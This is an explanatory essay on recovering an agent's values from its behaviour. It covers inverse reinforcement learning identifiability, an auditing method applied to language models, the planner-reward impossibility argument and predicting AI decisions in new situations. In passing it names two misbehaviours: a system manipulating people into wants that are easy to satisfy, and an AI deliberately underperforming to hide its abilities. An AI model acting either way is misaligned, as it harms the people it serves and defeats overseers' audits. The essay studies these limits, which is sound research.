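Mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on how much is at stake. With β = 0.5 and a gap of 4 between the options, a noisily rational agent in room A chooses B with odds of exp(0.5 × 4), or about 7.4 to 1, which is 88 percent of the time. An investigator who sees 88 percent can work back to the gap of 4, but could learn only that B is better from an agent that never erred. The investigator must know β to calculate the gap, because an agent with rewards twice as large and half the β would make exactly the same choices.

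Comparisons of fragments can even separate rewards 1 and 2 at a discount factor of 0.9. If asked to compare a later step in B with a later step in C, an agent with reward 1 would favour B, while an agent with reward 2 would be indifferent. Comparisons of whole runs from room A cannot separate the two rewards, because the runs total 10 and 6 under both. In practice, comparisons usually come from people teaching a system what they want. An investigator who put the same questions to an AI agent would have to trust that its answers reflect what drives its actions.

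The table applies only if the data come from the process the investigator has in mind. Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely perfectly optimal or noisily rational in exactly this way.

### Observing the same agent in several environments

An experimenter can also narrow the candidates by watching an agent with the same reward function in different environments. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally, that its rewards depend only on the state it reaches, and that the experimenter can choose how actions lead to states. Under these assumptions, they prove that a logarithmic number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover any non-constant reward function, up to scale and an added constant.

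A few tests can be enough because each one can halve the range in which a state's reward might lie. The experimenter assigns the worst state a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, then offers the agent a choice between a third state for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst, with everything afterwards the same. If the agent takes the third state, that state is worth at least 0.5, and the next test can offer a 75 percent chance of the best. Ten such tests locate the reward to within about a thousandth. If the experimenter can use only a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh show that greedily picking the most informative one at each stage is close to the best possible strategy.

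Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a stronger conclusion for agents that randomise in a known way. They first describe every reward function that fits one policy. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward function fits the choice probabilities π(a|s) and gives each state s the value v(s):

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

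Here λ measures how much the agent randomises. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities sum to 1 in each state, so they provide only 20 independent numbers, which leaves the 10 values of v free.

Observing the policy in a second environment, or at a second discount factor, gives another such equation for the same rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that if the pair is "value-distinguishing", either the two observations together identify the reward function up to a constant or no single reward function fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping the reward differently in the two environments can give the same result.

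In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to calculate whether the condition holds. For two discount factors in one environment, their test represents each action's effects as a matrix of transition probabilities, subtracts every other action's matrix from the first, and stacks the differences. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank one less than the number of states.

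For rooms A, B and C, the only nonzero row is (0, 1, −1), because the agent's choice matters only in A. The rank is 1 rather than the required 2, so two discount factors separate reward 1 from reward 2 but do not determine the whole reward function. For example, a bonus of 5 for leaving A by either door would never change a choice. If the agent could also wait in A, the rank would rise to 2 and the bonus would affect how often it waited.

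Passing this test does not guarantee accurate estimates. Suppose the investigator can measure the gap in value between B and C to within 0.1 at each discount factor. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the investigator can calculate the difference in reward between a later step in B and one in C to within 0.025. With 0.9 and 0.89, the error can reach 0.22, because the two observations are nearly the same.

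Cao and colleagues' result for different environments also assumes that rewards can depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. Suppose the door now leads to B only half the time, and otherwise to an empty room with no exit and no reward. If the first part of rewards 1 and 2 comes from choosing the door, wherever it leads, the door is worth 1 + 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 5.5 under reward 1 and 10 under reward 2, so the agents choose differently. But if it comes from arriving in B, the door is worth 5 under both, and both agents choose C. Changing the environment can't reveal shaping that depends on the next state; only changing the discount factor can.

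Some ambiguities remain after any number of observations. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous variable*, one whose changes depend only on its own previous value, such as the weather. A delivery robot might strongly prefer sunshine, but since it cannot affect the weather, the preference need never influence a delivery. The investigator can ignore this preference until the robot gains some control over the weather.

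### When the ambiguity matters

As with the two robots, whether the ambiguity matters depends on the question. An investigator does not need the results on multiple environments to predict what an agent will do in the same environment at the same discount factor. Nearly all the kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues study are also enough to compute an optimal policy in that environment.

Error-free comparisons show how an agent ranks outcomes, but the ranking alone may not predict its choices when outcomes involve chance. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C could assign them rewards of 10, 6 and 0, or of 100, 6 and 0. Offered either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C, it would take B in the first case and the coin toss in the second.

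Working out an action's average reward in a new environment requires much more information. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes and the behaviour shows that its average reward is 4. The two rewards might both be 4, or they might be 124 and −116. If the first outcome becomes 90 percent likely, the average stays at 4 in one case and rises to 100 in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on outcomes in this way, we can choose any average for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and some reward function will produce those averages and still fit the old data. The proof requires that rewards have no size limit. If the investigator knows that both rewards in the example lie between 0 and 8, the new average must be between 0.8 and 7.2.

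Whether the ambiguity matters also depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any reward function that produces good imitation is enough to train a machine to imitate an expert, but understanding the expert's motives requires the right one. In the example of the robot that seemed to like lifts, either reward function would do for training a second delivery robot, but only one correctly describes what the first robot values.

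### Recovering the objectives of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt so far in *The Alignment Auditor*. They criticise earlier work for usually producing a single reward estimate that may be overconfident, and instead estimate a probability distribution over reward functions.

They began with models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters and trained each to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. This gave them a known objective to look for. For each prompt, they took one continuation of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from the trained model and one from the original. They assumed that the reward of a text is a weighted sum of numerical features, taken from the language model's own internal representation, and that the trained model prefers its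 own continuation with probability

1/(1 + exp(−α × (reward of its text − reward of the original's text)))

where α is fixed. They then estimated a distribution over the weights in five rounds of data, starting each round from the result of the one before.

The inferred reward ranked the trained model's text above the original's in 75 percent of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model and 77 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Given one toxic and one non-toxic text, it ranked them correctly about 83 percent of the time for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger. In a second test, where the hidden objective was helpfulness, it ranked about 73 percent of pairs correctly for both models. These results show that the method can recover a good deal about an objective when the researchers have chosen it themselves and the method's assumptions roughly hold.

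The evidence that the method removes non-identifiability is weaker. Bou and colleagues measure the spread of the distribution by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0 and 75.2 percent). The model's internal vectors have 2,048 components, so if each has its own weight, the typical variance shrank by only about 29 percent. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the same data are processed in one batch or five, so the drop must come from the amount of data or from approximations in the calculation.

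Bou and colleagues treat the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others, and this is one of those approximations that can make an unidentifiable quantity look settled. The earlier battery log, which records only the difference between charging and use, shows how. If both numbers have a prior variance of 1 and the log has 99 entries, each with a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior variance of each number is about 0.50, and more entries would never bring it below 0.5. Under the independence approximation it is 0.01 and keeps falling as entries are added. Features of text are usually correlated, so the published figures may understate how many reward functions still fit.

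Bou and colleagues also retrained the original model with the inferred reward. After one round of data, the retrained model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, its text was coherent and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for training. They present it as strong evidence that they had recovered the model's true objective, but any reward function that leads to the same behaviour would pass this test, so it cannot distinguish the true objective from others that would leave the same record.

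The distribution does help identify where it is unreliable. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity classifier that used only the text scored 0.55 to 0.58. The variance was also higher for texts unlike those in the training data.

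An auditor with access to both models could compare the probabilities they assign to each text, as well as samples of their output. The training maximised the average reward minus β times a penalty for departing from a reference model. If the reference is the original model and training reaches the optimum, the probability of each text is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). An auditor who knows β can then multiply the change in a text's log-probability by β to get its reward, up to a constant for each prompt. For the same prompt, a text whose probability doubled would have a reward β × ln 4 higher than one whose probability halved. Real training stops short of the optimum and changes other habits too, so these estimates would reflect side effects as well as the objective.

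Both approaches treat each answer as a single choice with no later consequences, so discounting and most forms of shaping do not arise. An AI agent on a long task chooses actions partly for what they make possible later. If it keeps copying files to a backup folder, it may value the backups themselves or only the finished task they protect, and at a single discount factor its choices could be the same either way.

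## Inferring values when the agent's rationality and beliefs are also unknown

In an example from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), a student starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, but the behaviour would also fit a student who wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can't correct for such misjudgements, because it assumes that an agent makes either no mistakes or random ones.

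*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a *planner-reward pair* (p, R), where R is the agent's reward function and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, so its argument does not depend on a shortage of data.

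### Three explanations of one policy

Suppose a delivery robot can be in two states, charged or low on battery, and has two actions, delivering and recharging. It delivers when charged and recharges when low. Three simple reward functions fit this policy:

| State and action | Does the robot do this? | Reward for each action taken | Negated reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, delivers | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
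| Charged, recharges | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, delivers | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, recharges | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Given the reward in the third column, it delivers when charged and recharges when low. An *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it does the same when given the negated reward. An *indifferent* planner ignores the reward function and always returns this policy, so it fits a reward of zero or any other reward function. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong describes the three explanations in terms of people: we are always fully rational, we are always fully anti-rational, or we don't prefer anything to anything.

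Observing the robot in more environments would not help here, although moving the camera distinguished the battery-saver from the camera-avoider. Amin and Singh's experimenter could narrow down the rewards by varying the environment only because they knew the agent always acted optimally. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p with reward −R gives the same policy as p with reward R, because the two minus signs cancel. This holds in every environment, so no test of behaviour can distinguish an agent that pursues a goal well from one that has the opposite goal and consistently acts against it.

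The indifferent planner may seem contrived, since someone has to write a new one for each policy. A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation of the policy.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the reasonable pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. A simplicity prior makes each candidate half as probable for every extra bit its program needs. Their argument has four steps:

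1. A program that describes a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add the instruction "apply the planner to the reward". No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program for the policy becomes any of the three pairs above with a short addition, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this policy does". These pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.
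3. A program for the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgement about what the agent wants and where it goes wrong, becomes its exact opposite with two changes of sign. Simplicity hardly distinguishes an agent's values from their negative.
4. The reasonable pair is probably well above the minimum, because it contains information about which habits are biases that the policy does not contain.

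The three simple pairs also predict new behaviour as well as the reasonable one does. If the shortest program for a chess player's moves is a search for checkmate, the indifferent planner can include that search and so predict the same move in a new position.

The first three steps are only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language designed to write the reasonable pair as the single character "0" would make that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like changing a sign or finding a maximum take little code, but they rely on intuition for what counts as "little". Defining a reasonable language is an open problem in the theory of complexity.

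They state the fourth step as a conjecture, and which pair the simplicity prior favours may depend on it. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits and each addition takes 20. If the reasonable pair takes 1,200 bits, the prior favours the indifferent planner by a factor of 2¹⁸⁰. But if the reasonable pair is itself the shortest, at 1,000 bits, the prior may favour it by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. A small difference in length can therefore mean a large difference in probability. This problem affects the result about opposite values less, because "maximise" and "minimise" take about the same space in most languages.

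Evidence for the conjecture comes from human psychology. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. These findings make it plausible that a reasonable pair contains a lot of extra information, but nobody has measured how many bits it contains.

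Although the paper is about human preferences, its mathematics applies to any agent with a policy. The case for its conjecture is harder to extend to other agents. If an engineer writes a robot's controller as "find the route that uses least battery", that may be the shortest program for the robot's policy. The program already separates the goal from the search, whereas a large neural network comes with no such separation.

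In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong states the general claim and illustrates it with an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another button until the outsider flips it back. We could describe the agent as wanting to press the first button and malfunctioning when someone flips the switch, or as wanting to follow the switch. We could describe an AI agent that changes its behaviour when an operator changes its instructions in the same two ways.

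Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting computing time as well as length would penalise the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but not the indifferent pair, which runs it only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't exclude zero reward, and limiting that of the planner alone doesn't exclude the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest.

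### The cost of acting on the wrong values

This ambiguity matters to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, but not to someone who only wants to predict the agent, because every compatible pair gives the same policy. *Regret* is how much less value the helper's policy achieves than the best possible policy, as measured by the agent's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret.

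For the proof, let R be the reward function with the largest difference in value between its best policy B and its worst policy W. That difference, M, is the greatest possible regret. If the helper follows some other policy, its regret under R is the value of B minus the value of its policy. Under −R, W is the best policy, so the helper's regret is the value of its policy minus the value of W, with both values still measured under R. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is at least M/2. For example, suppose one button is worth 1 to someone and another is worth −1, the helper doesn't know which is which, and pressing neither is worth 0. The greatest possible regret is 2. A helper who presses neither button has a regret of 1 in either case, while one who guesses has a regret of 0 or 2.

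This is a worst case, and it does not show how probable the bad reward function is. But that function is the negated reward, which behaviour cannot rule out.

A related ambiguity arises when the helper can change the person. Suppose a customer buys a product only after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The purchase fits an always rational planner with a reward function under which the product becomes valuable after the advertisement, but it also fits an unchanging reward function with a planner that stops being rational on seeing the advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that assigned even a small probability to the first explanation might deliberately manipulate people if it could give them wants that were very easy to satisfy.

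### Trading beliefs against desires

Even if we know that an agent is rational, different combinations of desires and beliefs may explain the same choices. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice plays poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have that pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has it.

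The same trade can be exact over a whole range of choices. Suppose an agent is offered bets that pay a if it rains and b if it stays dry. One agent gives rain a probability of 1/2 and counts a gain in rain double, perhaps because it will need a taxi. Another gives rain a probability of 2/3 and counts all gains equally. They value the bet at

½ × 2a + ½ × b = a + b/2

⅔ × a + ⅓ × b = ⅔ × (a + b/2)

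The second value is always two thirds of the first, so the agents rank all such bets in the same order. Choices reveal only the product of probability and weight, and many combinations have the same ratio of products:

| Probability of rain | Weight of a gain in rain | Weight of a gain in dry weather | Ratio of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 18 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
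| 9/10 | 2/9 | 1 | 2 to 1 |

New evidence about the weather may not help us tell them apart either. Suppose both agents see dark clouds and consider them three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. One agent's odds of rain rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the other's rise from 2:1 to 6:1. After weighting, the ratio is 6:1 for both, so they still accept the same bets.

Economists call preferences *state-dependent* if the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, but it assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. Under that assumption, the probability of rain in the table can only be 2/3, but the choices do not show that the assumption is true.

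In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) allow the value of a gain to vary with the state. They also require an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with the ones it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. For example, both agents would choose 10 if it rains over 15 if it stays dry. If we asked them to suppose that rain has a probability of exactly 1/2, the agent that counts gains in rain double would still choose the 10, but the other would choose the 15.

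According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this system does not guarantee a unique probability, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution. The paper also elaborates a different system, which Karni and Schmeidler first designed in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980) and which does give a unique probability. In the 2016 paper of the same title, the agent also has preferences over lotteries whose prizes include the state itself, such as a 50 percent chance of "rain and a gain of 10". These preferences must agree with the agent's other preferences within each state. An investigator cannot award rain as a prize, so in practice they would have to ask the agent what it would choose and trust the answer.

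The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze studied agents that can influence which state occurs. If a gain of 10 is certain in any weather, the agent that counts gains in rain double would give something up to make rain more likely, and the other would not. This difference can be seen in ordinary behaviour, but only when the agents can influence the weather.

Suppose an AI agent checks for a backup before every deletion. It may believe that backups fail 10 percent of the time and count a lost file as a loss of 10, or believe that they fail 1 percent of the time and count a lost file as a loss of 100. Either way, the expected loss from deleting without checking is 1, so the agent always checks if it counts the effort of a check as a loss of 0.5. The difference matters if the company then convinces the agent that the failure rate is 1 percent. An agent that had believed 10 percent now expects a loss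 of 0.1 and stops checking, while one that had always believed 1 percent keeps checking.

### Normative assumptions and shared human nature

Armstrong's answer to the ambiguity is to add *normative assumptions*, which he defines as assumptions that distinguish planner-reward pairs even though the pairs give the same policy. One candidate is that people's statements of regret are accurate. If someone buys a gym membership, never goes, and later regrets not going, then under this assumption we count the missed exercise as a mistake rather than a preference for staying at home. Armstrong considers extending this to anything people say about their values, but people sometimes lie or mislead.

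Expressed regret is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. An indifferent planner can produce the words "I wish I had gone" as well as the missed visits. The statement is evidence about values only under the added assumption that expressed regret reflects them. That assumption is doubtful for an AI agent that apologises after deleting a folder, because training may have rewarded apologies whatever the agent was pursuing.

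In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong accepts that people can infer preferences from behaviour, given the mental machinery they have inherited for working out what others want. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the machinery supplies the assumption that the inference needs. The machinery is similar from person to person, so two observers reach similar conclusions about a third, who reaches a similar conclusion by introspection. Many people feel that the theorem must be wrong because they read each other's wishes from behaviour every day and the others confirm that they were right.

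Observers would agree just as strongly if they all shared the same error, so their agreement does not show that the assumption is true. The third person's confirmation is better evidence, to the extent that people know their own minds. Armstrong expects the machinery to work in typical human situations and to fail for very different minds, including AI systems. Whether it works is harder to judge for a language model. The model learned to write from human text, so its explanations will sound familiar to a human reader whether or not familiar motives produced them.

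A commenter on the same post objected that values are like the files on a computer. You could simulate the computer's physics completely without mentioning files, so Armstrong's argument would also "prove" that computers have none. But files are a useful approximate description, and so are values. The commenter roughly defined a person's values as whatever their actions promote better than most other possible actions would. This definition would exclude the anti-greedy robot, but it builds in competence, which is also a normative assumption, though a mild one that most people would accept.

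### Learning an agent's biases from data

If an agent's biases were known, they could even help an observer infer its values. A figure in *Human irrationality* (2021) shows someone near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

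Shah and colleagues tested whether software could learn the biases instead of being told them. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small mazes with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some were overconfident about where their moves would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the twelve kinds also chose partly at random. The software represented the planner as a neural network and searched for a planner and reward functions that together reproduced 8,000 policies.

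They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They note that this isn't enough, because an agent that maximises R in every maze also minimises −R in every maze. They therefore tried two additions. In one, they gave the software the true rewards behind 7,000 of the policies, so it had to infer only the remaining 1,000. In the other, they gave it none of the rewards, but first trained the network to model an optimal agent and then adjusted it to the data.

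The researchers scored each method by how much of the maximum possible reward someone would collect by planning with the inferred rewards. The second column of figures shows how often the learned planner and rewards predicted an optimal agent's moves in new mazes:

| Method | Reward collected, average over all agents | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
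| Assume it errs at random | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

For all twelve kinds of agent, the version in the last row predicted the agent's moves best but recovered almost nothing of what the agent valued. An investigator who judged these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the worst one for inferring values.

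The methods that worked depended on an added assumption, either that the agent is close to optimal or that someone already knows what it wants in some tasks. Developers who study an AI system might think they know what it wants in some tasks because they know the reward they used in training. But they are usually trying to find out whether the trained system values that reward.

The experiment also shows that some wrong assumptions do much more harm than others. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner for an optimal agent, they recovered 98.1 percent of the reward for optimal agents and at least 87 percent for every biased agent that didn't choose at random. For agents that were otherwise optimal but chose at random to some degree, they recovered 8.7 percent. They tested only simulated agents in simple mazes.

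### Weighing goals by the intelligence they imply

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, proposes to prefer goals that are simple and that the agent pursues well. A summary of her proposal on the forum LessWrong gives the probability of a utility function U, which here plays the part of the reward function, as

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent does)

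where K(U) is the complexity of U in bits. The denominator is small if the agent is much better at achieving U than a random policy would be, and this raises the probability of U.

To see how the proposal treats the three pairs, suppose that the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits and that random policies are more probable the simpler they are. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the right-hand side, so each extra point doubles the probability. The figures are invented:

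| Candidate goal | Complexity in bits | Chance that a random policy does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple goal that the agent pursues well | 50 | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 250 |
| The opposite of that goal | 55 | About 1 | −55 |
| Nothing (zero reward) | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Each action the agent takes | 1,020 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | −20 |

The simple goal ranks first by a wide margin, and the opposite goal ranks last. This improves on a simplicity prior alone, which could hardly distinguish the two.

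The result depends on how we define a random policy. If every sequence of actions is equally probable and the agent makes 10,000 choices between two options, a random policy has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching them all. The last candidate then scores 8,980. It would probably beat the simple goal if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, because under the last candidate every mistake counts as something the agent wanted. A reader of the summary raised this problem, and another replied that a simplicity prior over policies solves it. But that prior has to penalize computing time as well as program length. Otherwise "find the policy that scores best by U" is a short program that does at least as well as the agent, and the prior would give it too high a probability for the 2⁻³⁰⁰ in the table to be possible.

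*Finding Goals in the World Model*, which describes a simplified version of Kosoy's proposal, acknowledges that it makes roughly the same assumptions as Shah and colleagues, namely that the agent plans consistently and is close to optimal. It also suggests testing the method on simpler agents with known goals to find the right balance between simplicity and intelligence. The formula makes the assumption of competence precise but still depends on it. An AI system that deliberately performed badly to hide its abilities would violate that assumption, and the formula would give its real goal too low a probability.

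Several utility functions can lead to the same best policy, even for a perfectly competent agent. This is why a conjecture in Kosoy's research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), is false as stated.

### Is there always a fact to find?

All these methods treat an agent's values as real but hard to discover. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and tries to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis listed principles that a good answer has to satisfy. Karl's beliefs and desires should by and large make sense of what he does, and be the kind that someone with his history could sensibly have.

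Lewis saw such principles as part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire". On this view, someone who proposes that the delivery robot hates everything it does has misunderstood the word "hates". Lewis wrote in 1983 that fit with behaviour alone is not enough, because we can take any set of beliefs and desires that fits and scramble it into a perverse set that fits equally well. He still believed there was normally a right answer. He thought that if someone proved that all the known principles allowed two perfect solutions, this would show that we had not yet found all the principles.

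Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, also held that we can interpret people only by assuming that they are mostly rational and mostly right about the world. He accepted that several interpretations might remain, but this did not trouble him. They could be like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which both describe the same temperature correctly. Doubling every reward is a similar change of scale. The two agents that bet on rain differ by more than scale, because they would choose differently if both became convinced that rain had a probability of 1/2.

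Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a system by working out what it ought to do, given the beliefs and goals it ought to have. For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and goals, and no further fact could show that it lacks them. If two interpretations predicted a system equally well, there might be no fact that made one of them right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to measure, roughly, how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues some goal with occasional errors. A high score means that it is useful to describe the system as pursuing that goal, but another description could be equally useful.

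Dennett's view handles the anti-greedy robot well, since nobody gains anything by describing it that way. It works less well for a person who buys a gym membership and doesn't go. They may want to exercise but be weak-willed, or they may want to stay at home and have been too optimistic when they signed up. Both interpretations might predict the same visits, but a friend who wanted to help would push them to go under the first and help them cancel under the second. If there is no fact about which is right, the friend cannot settle the question by observing more carefully and has to decide what counts as helping.

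People may also lack a settled preference before someone asks them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises AI researchers for assuming that a utility function can represent what people want, and argues that people construct many of their preferences and that some of their values are incommensurable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of survey questions changes how people describe their own values. A survey using one order could record the answers accurately, but people might not have held those values in that form before they were asked.

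## Predicting decisions in situations the record does not cover

An investigator who knows exactly what an agent values may still be unable to predict its next decision, because the decision also depends on what the agent expects its actions to cause. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much a record of an agent's past decisions and their results narrows down what the agent might do in a new situation.

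### Two world models that fit the same patients

Their main example is a medical AI that gives each patient treatment 0 or treatment 1 and aims for as many recoveries as possible. Recovery depends on the treatment, the patient's blood pressure (level A or B), and hidden factors such as fitness. The AI has learned how often each treatment works on its present patients. Its owners now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level A. They want to know which treatment it will choose.

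Bellot and colleagues construct two *world models* that the AI might be using, each a complete account of what causes what. Both models divide the patients into five equally common hidden types:

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers, according to the record | Recovers at level A, model M | Recovers at level A, model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | With treatment 1 only | With treatment 1 only | With treatment 1 only |
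| 2 | B | With treatment 1 only | With neither | With treatment 0 only |
| 3 | B | With treatment 0 only | With treatment 1 only | With treatment 0 only |
| 4 | A | With either | With either | With either |
| 5 | B | With neither | With treatment 1 only | With treatment 0 only |

The models make the same predictions for every patient in the record, with 60 percent recovering with treatment 1 and 40 percent with treatment 0. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4 in the new situation, because the second drug changes nothing for a patient already at level A. They can differ about the other three types because nobody has seen those types at level A. With blood pressure fixed, model M predicts that 80 percent will recover with treatment 1 and 20 percent with treatment 0. Model N predicts 40 percent with treatment 1 and 80 percent with treatment 0. An AI using model M would therefore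 keep choosing treatment 1, while one using model N would switch to treatment 0.

### When an observer can rule a decision out

Bellot and colleagues make four main assumptions:

- The AI's world model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the record was made. They call such an AI *grounded*.
- The AI always chooses the decision that its model scores highest.
- The observer can see the score of each outcome, which lies between 0 and 1, and the record includes every decision often enough to show its effects.
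- The AI knows what has changed in the new situation.

Under these generous assumptions, the observer knows the agent's goal and that it is rational. The only unknown is how the agent thinks the world works.

The record still narrows the possibilities. The 40 percent of patients who are at level A anyway will respond as before, so all of them will recover with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0. The AI could expect any recovery rate among the remaining 60 percent. Its estimate of the overall recovery rate must therefore lie between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0.

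In the least favourable case for treatment 1, the AI's estimate is 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0, a gap of −0.4. In the least favourable case for treatment 0, the estimate is 0.2 for treatment 0 and 1 for treatment 1, a gap of −0.8. Bellot and colleagues report these two gaps as bounds. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without any record it could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The range extends to both sides of zero, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. Nor can the observer conclude that the AI is more likely to choose treatment 1 because most of the range favours it, since the bounds do not give the probability of any world model within them.

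To rule out a decision, the observer has to find another whose lowest possible estimate is above the highest possible estimate for the first. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if

P₁(level A and recovers) > P₀(level A and recovers) + P₀(level B)

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities in the record for patients given treatment 1 and treatment 0. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever a condition of this kind fails, two world models exist that fit the record and lead to different choices, so a cleverer analysis of the same record would not help.

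The condition is easier to meet if the new situation resembles a common one in the record. Suppose the recovery rates at level A stay the same but a share p of the patients are at level A anyway. The condition becomes p > 0.5p + (1 − p), which holds when p is above two thirds. If p is 90 percent, the AI's estimate would be at least 0.9 for treatment 1 and at most 0.55 for treatment 0. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1, even though nobody has tested that treatment on patients taking the second drug.

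Weaker assumptions give wider bounds:

| What the observer assumes | Least advantage of treatment 1 | Least advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model matches the record exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's model may differ from the record by a total variation distance of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90 percent of recorded recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
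| The share of patients at level A rises from 40 to 90 percent for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, and nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

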